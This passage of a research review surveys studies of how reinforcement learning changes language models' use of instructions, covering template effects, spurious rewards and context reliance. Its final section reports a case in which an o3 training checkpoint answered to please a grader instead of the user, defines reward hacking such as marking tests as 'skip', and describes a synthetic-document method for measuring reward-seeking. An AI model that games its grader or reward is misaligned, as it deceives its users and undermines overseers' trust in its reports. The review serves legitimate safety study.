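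In each of ten training rounds, each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers trained it to make the highest-scoring answer more probable and the lowest-scoring one less probable. They then tested the models on 58 to 62 new prompts per task, with a list of principles in the prompt requiring the opposite of what training had rewarded. All five models followed the principles less and less as training went on.

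The main version of the test asked the four choice models to state the answer they believed correct before working through the principles, which may have encouraged the trained answer. Another version simply told them to follow the principles rigorously. This raised obedience on average, but obedience still declined during training in most tasks.

Because the researchers trained models in both directions on each choice, the decline can't be due to one option being generally more attractive. The curves showing the decline come from a single run per task and have no error bars. With about 60 test prompts, each point on a curve has a standard error of up to 6 or 7 percentage points, so the agreement between the five tasks is better evidence than any one curve. The experiment doesn't show whether the principles lost their effect or were merely outweighed by the training. Testing this would require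 also giving the same trained models principles that agree with their training, then comparing the log-odds under the two sets of principles.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, sometimes override a condition stated in the prompt. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle whose prompt describes a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile". The number of rabbits therefore never changes, but a reasoning model treated the pair as temporarily infertile and solved the famous Fibonacci problem about breeding rabbits instead.

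The researchers collected 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles of this kind, each a well-known problem with a condition changed so that the usual solution fails. They then compared seven pairs of models without and with long reasoning. Their main score counts only attempts in which a language model judged that the first 15 paragraphs of working reflected the changed condition, and gives the percentage of those attempts that reached the right answer. Five of the pairs scored as follows:

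| Without long reasoning → with it | Changed AIME problems | Changed MATH500 problems | Changed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 59.1 → 49.2 | 56.0 → 47.6 | 40.9 → 39.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off → on | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
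| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 65.9 |

The largest drops are in the two Qwen3 rows, where both scores come from the same weights. Turning on reasoning doesn't change the weights, so these drops must come from what happens while the model writes. A long solution may give the model more chances to return to the familiar version of the problem. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 2,000 tokens, its plain accuracy on the changed AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%.

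The DeepSeek and QwQ rows do compare different weights. Their scores drop by 2 to 15 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 4 to 8 points. The researchers say they haven't established which part of reinforcement learning causes the rigidity. The familiar solutions might also come from pre-training, since famous puzzles appear in many documents.

The stated condition still had some influence on Qwen3-32B. The researchers tried adding three hints, which said that the problem contained no errors and that the model must follow it as written. The best hint raised plain accuracy on the changed AIME problems from 30% to 43%, without lowering accuracy on the original ones.

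### Constraints on mathematics problems

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, measured how well models followed instructions before and after training on mathematics. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. They trained four base models on problems from a set of about 40,000, either by having them imitate another model's long solutions or by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the model met every constraint, followed by its average score on mathematics tests.

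| Base model | Before training | After imitation | After RL | Mathematics, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 1.21 → 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 10.48 | 13.59 → 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 8.33 | 18.91 → 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 7.85 | 20.68 → 32.61 |

All four models obeyed less often after reinforcement learning, but the scores have standard errors of about 1.5 points, so only the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly more than chance. Imitation lowered that model's score further than reinforcement learning did, and adding reinforcement learning after imitation barely changed it (from 7.86 to 7.62). Training without rewards can therefore weaken obedience too.

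A small change to the reward also prevented most of the loss. When the researchers added 0.1 for including the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.52, close to its score before training. This bonus was unrelated to the constraints. If the model had become worse at following constraints because correct answers were its only goal, it is hard to see why rewarding a format would prevent most of the decline.

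The length of the reasoning may explain more. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, rewarding correct answers in every run but varying the limit on answer length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 17.14% to 19.05%. With a limit of 8,000, it fell to 14.29%. The differences are small for a test of this size, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer.

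To test that suggestion, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met every constraint on 59.29% of prompts, up from 43.81%, though its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. A model that had stopped using instructions would not have improved when the same sentence appeared again. Repetition did little for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The average share of constraints it met rose only from 32.26% to 33.14%, and its mathematics accuracy fell from 51.90% to 30.00%. Of the three models in this test, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B fits the view best.

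### A higher average with more complete failures

On requests that aren't mathematics problems, mathematics training can raise average obedience, as the gains on IFEval in *SimpleRL-Zoo* suggested. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found that such an average can hide a loss. They trained two models with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems, then sampled 32 answers to each prompt in IFEval and IFBench. The changes in percentage points were:

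| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Prompts with at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Before training, on many prompts, the models met the constraints in only some attempts. After training, more prompts had 32 successes and more had none. The mathematics reward never depended on these constraints, so it didn't teach the models which to obey. Training made their behaviour more uniform across attempts, so the success rate on a prompt rose or fell depending on whether the usual answer happened to comply. Each configuration had only one training run, so the sizes of the changes could differ in another run.

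The two papers suggest that the effect depends on the kind of prompt. Fu and colleagues added constraints to mathematics problems, where training had rewarded a particular way of answering, and average compliance fell, but compliance rose on the broader requests in IFEval. A habit tied to mathematics problems would produce this pattern, but the papers used different models, so the comparison is tentative.

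### Context-parametric inversion

None of these experiments explains how training that never penalises use of the prompt could reduce that use. Work on supervised fine-tuning suggests a possible mechanism. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families on three instruction datasets. When the prompt contradicted what a model had learned in pre-training, the model's reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell during fine-tuning.

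In some of the tests, the model was given a passage that implied a false answer, such as that the capital of France was Lyon, and was checked on whether it answered from the passage. In another, it had to end a well-known saying with the wrong word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Llama2-7B's average reliance on the prompt across the tests rose from 30% to 60% early in fine-tuning and then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept rising, so it wasn't simply getting worse.

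Goyal and colleagues traced the fall in reliance on the prompt to training examples whose context repeats what the model has already learned. For example, a model may be able to answer which country Lionel Messi plays for without a passage about his career. They ruled out two simpler causes by filtering the training data. Removing examples that mentioned countries or capitals did not prevent the fall on questions about capitals, and neither did keeping only the 30% or so of examples that came with a context. But reliance on the prompt barely fell when they removed the quarter of the data whose answers the model could best predict without the context.

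They explain this with a simplified network that receives three tokens: a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Its scores for the possible answers are

$$\sigma_c\, v(c) + \sigma_s\, v(s) + \sigma_r\, v(r),$$

where $v$ is the support that a token gives to each answer and the attention weights $\sigma$ add up to 1. More attention to the subject therefore leaves less for the context and the relation. If pre-training has already linked Thailand with Bangkok, the subject is enough to produce the answer.

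At the start of fine-tuning, the model does badly on examples that need the context. In this kind of training, an example's update grows with the probability that the model gives to wrong answers, so these examples dominate and push attention towards the context. Once the model has learned them, they have little further effect. The remaining updates come mostly from examples that the model can answer from memory, and these push attention back to the subject.

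| | Wrong-answer probability, context needed | Wrong-answer probability, context redundant | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 towards the context |
| Later in training | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 towards the subject |

If the prompt says "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital", the model answers Chiang Mai early in training and is more likely to answer Bangkok later. The proof covers only two updates to some of the weights in a one-layer network, with the rest fixed. In Llama2-7B, attention to the context also rose and then fell, but the paper doesn't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

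The same could happen with instructions that ask for what a model would do anyway, since they are also redundant. But Goyal and colleagues studied only supervised training, which keeps raising the probability of the example reply even after the model is good at producing it. In GRPO, a prompt stops affecting training once every answer in its group earns the full reward. The late shift back towards memory might therefore be weaker or end sooner under reinforcement learning.

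There is also evidence that fine-tuned models can still use their context. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from three families on prompts that contradict what they learned in training. When the prompt only substituted a false fact, the tuned models followed it much less often than the base models. When a coherent passage supported the false fact, both kinds of model followed it 88% to 100% of the time. Lower reliance on the prompt isn't always a fault, because rejecting an unsupported falsehood can be sensible.

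### Training on varied instructions

Defenders of the view that reward teaches models to read instructions have a strong reply to all this evidence, because the reward never changed with the instruction in any of these runs. Howe and Carroll rewarded one preference per model and introduced the written principles only after training. The mathematics runs rewarded correct answers and never rewarded obedience to a constraint. The results therefore show the effect of narrow training, but not what happens when the reward varies with the instruction.

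Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to use the context when reward favours doing so, as it did in the game with locked chests that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built. The gains that Pyatkin and colleagues obtained on unfamiliar constraints suggest the same is true of written instructions.

The data can make the same difference in supervised training. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained on examples with a context rely more on that context and less on knowledge stored in their weights. The 2024 version of *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* reports that ordinary instruction datasets contain few examples that require the context. In its experiments, models fine-tuned with a special token marking those examples used the context more when the token appeared in the prompt.

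Mixing contradictory examples into the training data has a narrower effect. Goyal and colleagues added passages with altered facts to the Alpaca dataset, equal to 10% of its size. The model then relied more on false biographies in the prompt, which resembled the added passages, but it was no better at ending a saying with the wrong word when instructed to. Its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages are true, dropped from 76% to 62%. Training on one kind of conflict evidently did not teach the model a general rule that the prompt takes priority.

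A reward for obeying constraints can make a model neglect the rest of the prompt, as it did for Pyatkin and colleagues. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that publicly released models met more constraints after such training but gave worse answers. They add a bonus for answers to which the starting checkpoint assigns high probability when given the request without its constraints, so the reward covers both the request and the constraints. Models trained this way beat their starting checkpoints in 40 of 45 comparisons on tests that grade more than obedience to constraints.

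Broader grading may also limit the damage to other skills. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B only on instruction-following prompts, with a language model scoring each answer against a checklist. The model's IFEval score rose substantially, and its score on the MATH500 mathematics test rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. These results make a conflict between obedience and mathematics look avoidable. They don't show whether rewarding both correctness and obedience in a single run, on a mix of plain and constrained mathematics problems, would prevent the loss on MathIF.

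### Reversing the loss

Further training can restore average obedience, but it can also reduce mathematics performance. After their mathematics training, Wei and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning on constraints. The success rate per attempt rose on both IFEval and IFBench, but the mathematics score fell sharply. To limit that drop, they tried three strengths of a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The strongest penalty kept most of the mathematics performance but gave the smallest gains in obedience. When they trained in the opposite order, only 1.6% of the mathematics prompts still produced both right and wrong answers after 20 steps of mathematics training, so GRPO had almost nothing left to learn from.

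The change in the weights may be fairly shallow. On IFEval and IFBench, mathematics training changed the probabilities for the first token of a reply 24 to 32 times as much as those for tokens in the middle. Where the probabilities changed most, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three. A model that has mainly learned to begin its answers differently should be easier to change back than one that has lost the ability to follow instructions.

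Obedience is harder to restore through reward on prompts where the model rarely or never obeys. If mathematics training cuts the chance of obeying a constraint from 5% to 0.1%, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one success falls from 56% to 1.6%. Getting the same number of groups with a success would then take about 35 times as many attempts. This estimate assumes that the model learns each constraint separately. If obedience spreads between constraints, as switching tools spread between rules in the chest game, rewarding it on prompts where the model still sometimes complies could restore it on the others.

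## The view that much of the gap comes from measurement

Reinforcement learning changes more than how a model uses instructions. The model also practises with one chat template, becomes more likely to stop after its answer, and learns to put the final result where the grader checks for it. On the view that much of the gap comes from measurement, a starting checkpoint without these changes can appear to ignore an instruction that it uses just as well as the trained model does.

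Suppose two models respond equally well to the instruction "Answer in at most 50 words". Each writes a short enough answer 80% of the time with the instruction and 30% of the time without it. The trained model stops after its answer, but the starting checkpoint stops only a quarter of the time and otherwise goes on to invent further questions. A program that counts every word of the output would then mark those responses as too long, even when the answer itself was short enough.

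| | With the instruction | Without it | Instruction effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After RL | 80% | 30% | 50 | 2.7 |
| Starting checkpoint | 20% | 7.5% | 12.5 | 2.7 |

If only a fraction $s$ of a model's answers can score at all, and $p_+$ and $p_0$ are the rates at which it really complies with and without the instruction, then

$$\text{measured effect} = s\,p_+ - s\,p_0 = s\,(p_+ - p_0).$$

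The opposite-instruction contrast shrinks by the same factor, because subtracting one score from the other removes a disturbance that adds the same amount to both, but not one that multiplies both. The ratio of the two scores stays the same, as long as the instruction doesn't change how often the model stops.

### Unfamiliar templates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how far the template alone can move a base model's score. They gave two base models specialised in mathematics the same five sets of problems in four forms. One form was the template that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and asks for the reasoning and the answer between tags. The average scores were:

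| Form of the prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model solved almost nothing with the R1 template but more than a third of the problems without any template. Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of the smaller model, one with each template and one with the bare question. Given a suitable set of training problems, every version reached about 40%. The gain from training was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's template and 7 with the bare question. Liu and colleagues think the template destroys an ability that the model already has, and training then rebuilds it.

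Leaving out the template doesn't suit every model, though. The Llama and DeepSeek base models in the same study answered questions more often with the R1 template than without it. Using one form of prompt for all models will therefore favour some of them. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that the template also significantly changes the scores of Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that the *DAPO* run started from. Some of that run's gain may therefore depend on how its researchers measured the starting score.

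Even the position of an instruction can matter. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with five prompts:

| Prompt | Correct (%) | Answers in a readable format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for steps and a boxed answer, before the question | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
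| Request for steps and a boxed answer, after the question | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Long description of the answer format | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The first and third prompts contain the same request in the same words, but moving it from the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, to the end of the user's message raised the score by almost 14 points. The best prompt was a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" filler text, though Shao and colleagues note that other randomly chosen text did not always help. Researchers who compare the model with and without a stated objective could easily mistake this sensitivity to incidental changes in the prompt for use of the objective.

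### Answers that the grader cannot read

The last column of that table shows that the grader couldn't parse the format of about 21% of the answers to the first prompt. If it marked all of these wrong, the model's score of 49.4% means that it was right on 62.6% of the answers the grader could read. If the unreadable answers were right equally often, parsing them would have raised the score by 13 points with no change to the model. But readability can't explain all the differences between prompts, since the long description of the format produced the most readable answers and the placeholder text produced more correct ones.

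*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) compares two instruction-tuned models, TK-Instruct and T0, on classification tasks. TK-Instruct gave the exact right label 44.29% of the time and T0 34.03%, but about a third of T0's answers were not among the permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to those labels, T0 scored higher, at 51.31% compared with 47.12% for TK-Instruct.

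A model can also fail because it doesn't stop, as the untrained Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done on IFEval. Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-Math models were especially prone to repeating themselves. They tried a reward that gave 0 to any answer with a string repeated more than ten times and 1 to every other answer. This raised the models' mathematics scores, although the reward didn't depend on whether an answer was correct. On an instruction test, less repetition would look like better obedience to a maximum length. Running on would instead help the starting checkpoint if the instruction were to write at least 500 words.

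Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that most of them understate how well the starting checkpoint performs. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting checkpoint had in its developers' report or a standardised evaluation. They point to answer parsing, sampling temperature, limits on answer length and the lack of worked examples as reasons for the low starting scores. They compared published figures and didn't retest the models, so their analysis can't show how large each gain would be under a better evaluation, which might also raise the trained model's score. But it does show that a reported gain is hard to interpret when the score before training depends so much on the evaluation settings.

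### Instruction data in pre-training

The label "base model" can also distort the comparison. If the pre-training text contained requests with replies, the comparison is between a model with some instruction training and one with more. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template and used a language model to judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer pairs from chat models in its pre-training data. They suspect the developers joined each question to its answer as continuous text, which would explain why the models do best without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model, but they infer this from its behaviour and not from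 a record of its training data.

This error can make the gap look smaller or larger. Instruction data in pre-training raises the model's score before reinforcement learning, so the gap looks smaller than it would for a model pre-trained only on ordinary documents. But the data can also make the model easier to train, which makes the gap look larger. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved the base model Llama-3.2-3B. After they continued its pre-training on mathematical text, and in one version also on questions joined to their answers, the same reinforcement learning had a much larger effect.

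The OLMo models allow a closer comparison because their developers publish checkpoints from different stages of training. They trained OLMo 2 first on a broad collection of mostly web text and then, in a stage called mid-training, on a smaller, curated mixture that included task-focused data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model on newly generated arithmetic problems. It solved 2.5% at the end of the web stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, and 13.5% after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. People might call both checkpoints base models, although the second had trained on some task-focused data. The comparison doesn't isolate instruction data, because the curated mixture also contains other high-quality text, and the web text may contain some requests with replies.

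### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao and colleagues tested whether a rise in a model's score under a reward shows that the model learned what the reward was meant to teach. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems under different rewards.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
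| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

To reward wrong answers, the researchers took problems on which the model's most common answer was incorrect and rewarded only that answer. Many of these answers were probably close to the right ones, so the reward may still have favoured mostly sound reasoning.

Coin-toss rewards are harder to explain, because they favour no answer over another and the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the limit GRPO sets on each update. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction and a token has a probability of 0.9. Upward pushes never reach the limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but downward pushes stop having any effect once the probability falls to 0.72. On average, random pushes therefore make the token more probable. A token with a probability of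 0.1 can reach the limit in both directions, at 0.12 and 0.08. The limit should thus make common habits more common, however good or bad the answers are. When Shao and colleagues removed it, random rewards raised the score in some runs and lowered it in others. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO came to favour the option the starting policy already preferred.

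Training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, even though the model couldn't run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, solving 60.9% of problems when it did and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is roughly half of the actual gain. Without any training, making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4%.

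Random rewards did not help the OLMo 2 and Llama models, and sometimes made them worse. Researchers disagree about why. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes most of the gains to memorised test problems, and finds that only correct rewards help consistently on a new benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its researchers believe the Qwen models had not seen. According to the review, it also found gains in other model families and judged the effect of GRPO's limit too small to explain the gains. The review considers the question open.

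Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose that random and wrong rewards help only when the model is already good at the task, measured by how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts. They tested two models on mathematics and logic puzzles. The tests included SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, and Operation, a set of problems that define new mathematical operations. Neither model could complete any Operation problem from its opening words, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the results on that set.

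| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 |

Llama improved on Operation under every reward, which suggests the effect isn't specific to Qwen. On SynLogic, where Qwen2.5-7B solved almost no problems before training, correct rewards worked far better than random ones. One exception to the pattern is a set of counterfactual puzzles on which Wu and colleagues also class Qwen as strong, but where incorrect rewards lowered its score from 17.2 to 12.8.

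The same doubt applies to gains in instruction following after reinforcement learning. If researchers reward a model for meeting a stated objective and its score rises, the training may have taught it to use the objective, or may only have strengthened a habit that happens to score well. They could tell which by repeating the run with random rewards and comparing the gains.

Mao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to OLMo 2 after 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They replaced every training question with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve, and assigned the rewards at random. In one condition, they kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In that condition, the model's score on real arithmetic problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no recorded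 score was above 23%.

The instruction evidently mattered during training, because it prompted the model to write the kind of text that the updates could reinforce. But the rewards did not depend on whether the model obeyed it. The 68.5% figure is also a maximum, not an average. Random rewards were unreliable in this study, changing the average score by anywhere from −11.8 to +26.8 points across 12 mid-training checkpoints.

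### Instructions whose meaning made little difference

Older experiments raise a related doubt about whether models use the meaning of instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described this task properly, others were moderately or extremely misleading, and "null" templates contained the two sentences with no instruction. If the models used the meaning of an instruction, extremely misleading templates should have lowered their scores the most. Two sizes of T0 scored higher with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, but ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored higher with the extreme ones. GPT-3 and the larger T5 scored about the same with both.

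Every model in the study did significantly better with proper instructions than with at least one type of misleading template, so the study didn't show that meaning was irrelevant. But without any examples, GPT-3 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones, and worse with null templates, which contain no instruction. Comparing only proper instructions with no instruction would therefore have shown a gain that misleading instructions could also produce.

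Kung and Peng tested whether a model needs meaningful instructions during training. They fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 new ones. In one version, they cut the task definitions down to a list of possible labels for classification tasks and removed them entirely for tasks that required free text. Models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as those given the full definitions. In another version, the training examples had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training examples per task, this also made almost no difference to the scores.

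After training on one example per task, the share of the model's classification answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, and the share that were correct rose from about 13% to 43%. Choosing a permitted label at random would have been right 42.6% of the time, so the model could have made nearly all of this improvement just by learning to answer with a permitted label. With 200 examples per task, its accuracy reached 52%, so it eventually learned more than that.

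These results come from supervised fine-tuning of fairly small models. Kung and Peng already found a difference in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more varied instructions. When they replaced full definitions with stripped ones, without training Alpaca further, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-text tasks but only from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification. Among current models, the largest Qwen3.5 model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested clearly used the meaning of their request for incorrect options, but the smallest did not.

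Newer models can still benefit from false statements in a prompt. *TR-ICRL* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B messages about whether its earlier attempts had earned a reward, then let it try again. Accuracy was lower with false messages than with true ones, but higher than with ordinary prompting. The paper suggests that because the model keeps failing on hard questions, a message that it was wrong is often true by accident and leads it to reconsider.

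Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to respond to part of the prompt for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained with rewards learned to associate a superficial cue in the prompt with using a search tool, and then searched on mathematics problems that didn't require it. The effect appeared when the cue matched the type of task in at least 80% of the training examples and largely disappeared at 70% or below. Such a model depends more on its prompt than before, but rewording the prompt to remove the cue would reveal that it had learned a shortcut.

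### Results that measurement does not explain

Formatting problems can't explain the gains that Pyatkin and colleagues obtained on constraints absent from training. They started from tuned checkpoints that already wrote complete replies in a familiar template, and learning to stop or to box an answer wouldn't help a model follow an unfamiliar rule about word choice.

Measurement problems also don't easily explain why a model behaves in opposite ways under opposite instructions. In the toxicity test of InstructGPT, a classifier scored whatever the models wrote, so no program had to extract an answer from the text. The model with only supervised fine-tuning had already learned to write replies, but its scores differed between the two instructions only about a quarter as much as those of the model with reinforcement learning. If format were the main obstacle, supervised fine-tuning should have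 removed much of it. Random guessing among permitted labels doesn't explain the opposite behaviour well either, because a model that guesses behaves the same way under both instructions.

Whether rewards are correct also matters a great deal in some settings. At the end of OLMo 2's web stage, correct rewards raised its arithmetic score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. The same control can thus lead to opposite conclusions for two checkpoints of one model, so a result with random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math doesn't show what another starting checkpoint has learned from its rewards.

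## Whether trained models follow the instruction or the grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described a test in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray-looking block of metadata after the request mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It came from late in a reinforcement-learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). The run aimed to raise the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

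This case matters because a model can use a stated objective for two reasons. Suppose the prompt says "Answers are scored on brevity" and the model answers briefly. It may be doing what it thinks the user wants, or it may be using the sentence as information about what earns reward. Both lead to the same answer unless the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. The odd-number prompt creates such a conflict, but the note about the grader is also part of the prompt, so a model that simply gave more weight to the last thing it read would also answer 4. The researchers also picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

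### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking, because training can make good answers habitual in a model that has no concept of a grader. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake or for some further end, such as avoiding modification.

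Reward hacking is a strategy for getting reward, usually by exploiting a flaw in the grader. A model that has learned to mark every difficult software test as "skip" is reward hacking, but it may do so from narrow habit, without considering what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

Reward-seeking also differs from a fixed preference. Howe and Carroll trained fixed preferences into their models, and written principles increasingly failed to override them. A reward-seeker, by contrast, should reverse its behaviour if it comes to believe that the grader rewards the opposite, so researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing that belief.

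### Putting the belief in the weights

The easiest way to change a model's belief would be to state the new belief in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues distrust this method because a model may not believe their claims, which are false and often odd. One such claim is that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. One transcript from GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, raised the possibility that a stated grader preference was a trap.

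The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true. They described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automated code grader prefers list comprehensions, a Python shorthand that builds a list in one expression. A language model then expanded the description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show an AI model adopting the style, because the model being tested might simply copy it.

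One such belief is not enough to show that a model is seeking reward. If the model starts writing list comprehensions, it may have inferred that users want them too, or the documents may just have made comprehensions more likely by mentioning them. The researchers saw such an inference in a model they had built to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about a European law that required list comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote them. In these early trials, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

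The solution was to pair the grader with a rival that has the opposite preference. The rival is the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, which serves as a control because the model should care little about it. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the rival prefers ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, split equally between documents about the grader and documents about the rival.

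### The grader gap

Let $G_f, D_{\neg f}$ stand for the copy in which the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the rival $D$ prefers its opposite. The grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is the share of outputs with the feature. If 70% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 40% of the second copy's do, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. For most of its analyses the full paper uses log-odds instead of plain rates.

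The measure works like the opposite-instruction contrast, with beliefs in place of instructions. In a simplified version, let $b$ be the log-odds of the feature after any effect of merely reading about it, $g$ the pull of the grader's preference and $d$ the pull of the rival's. If these add up, then

$$\text{gap in log-odds} = (b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d).$$

As in that contrast, the shared term $b$ cancels, so the gap measures only the grader's pull relative to the rival's. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both or weighs them equally.

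### Models built to favour one party

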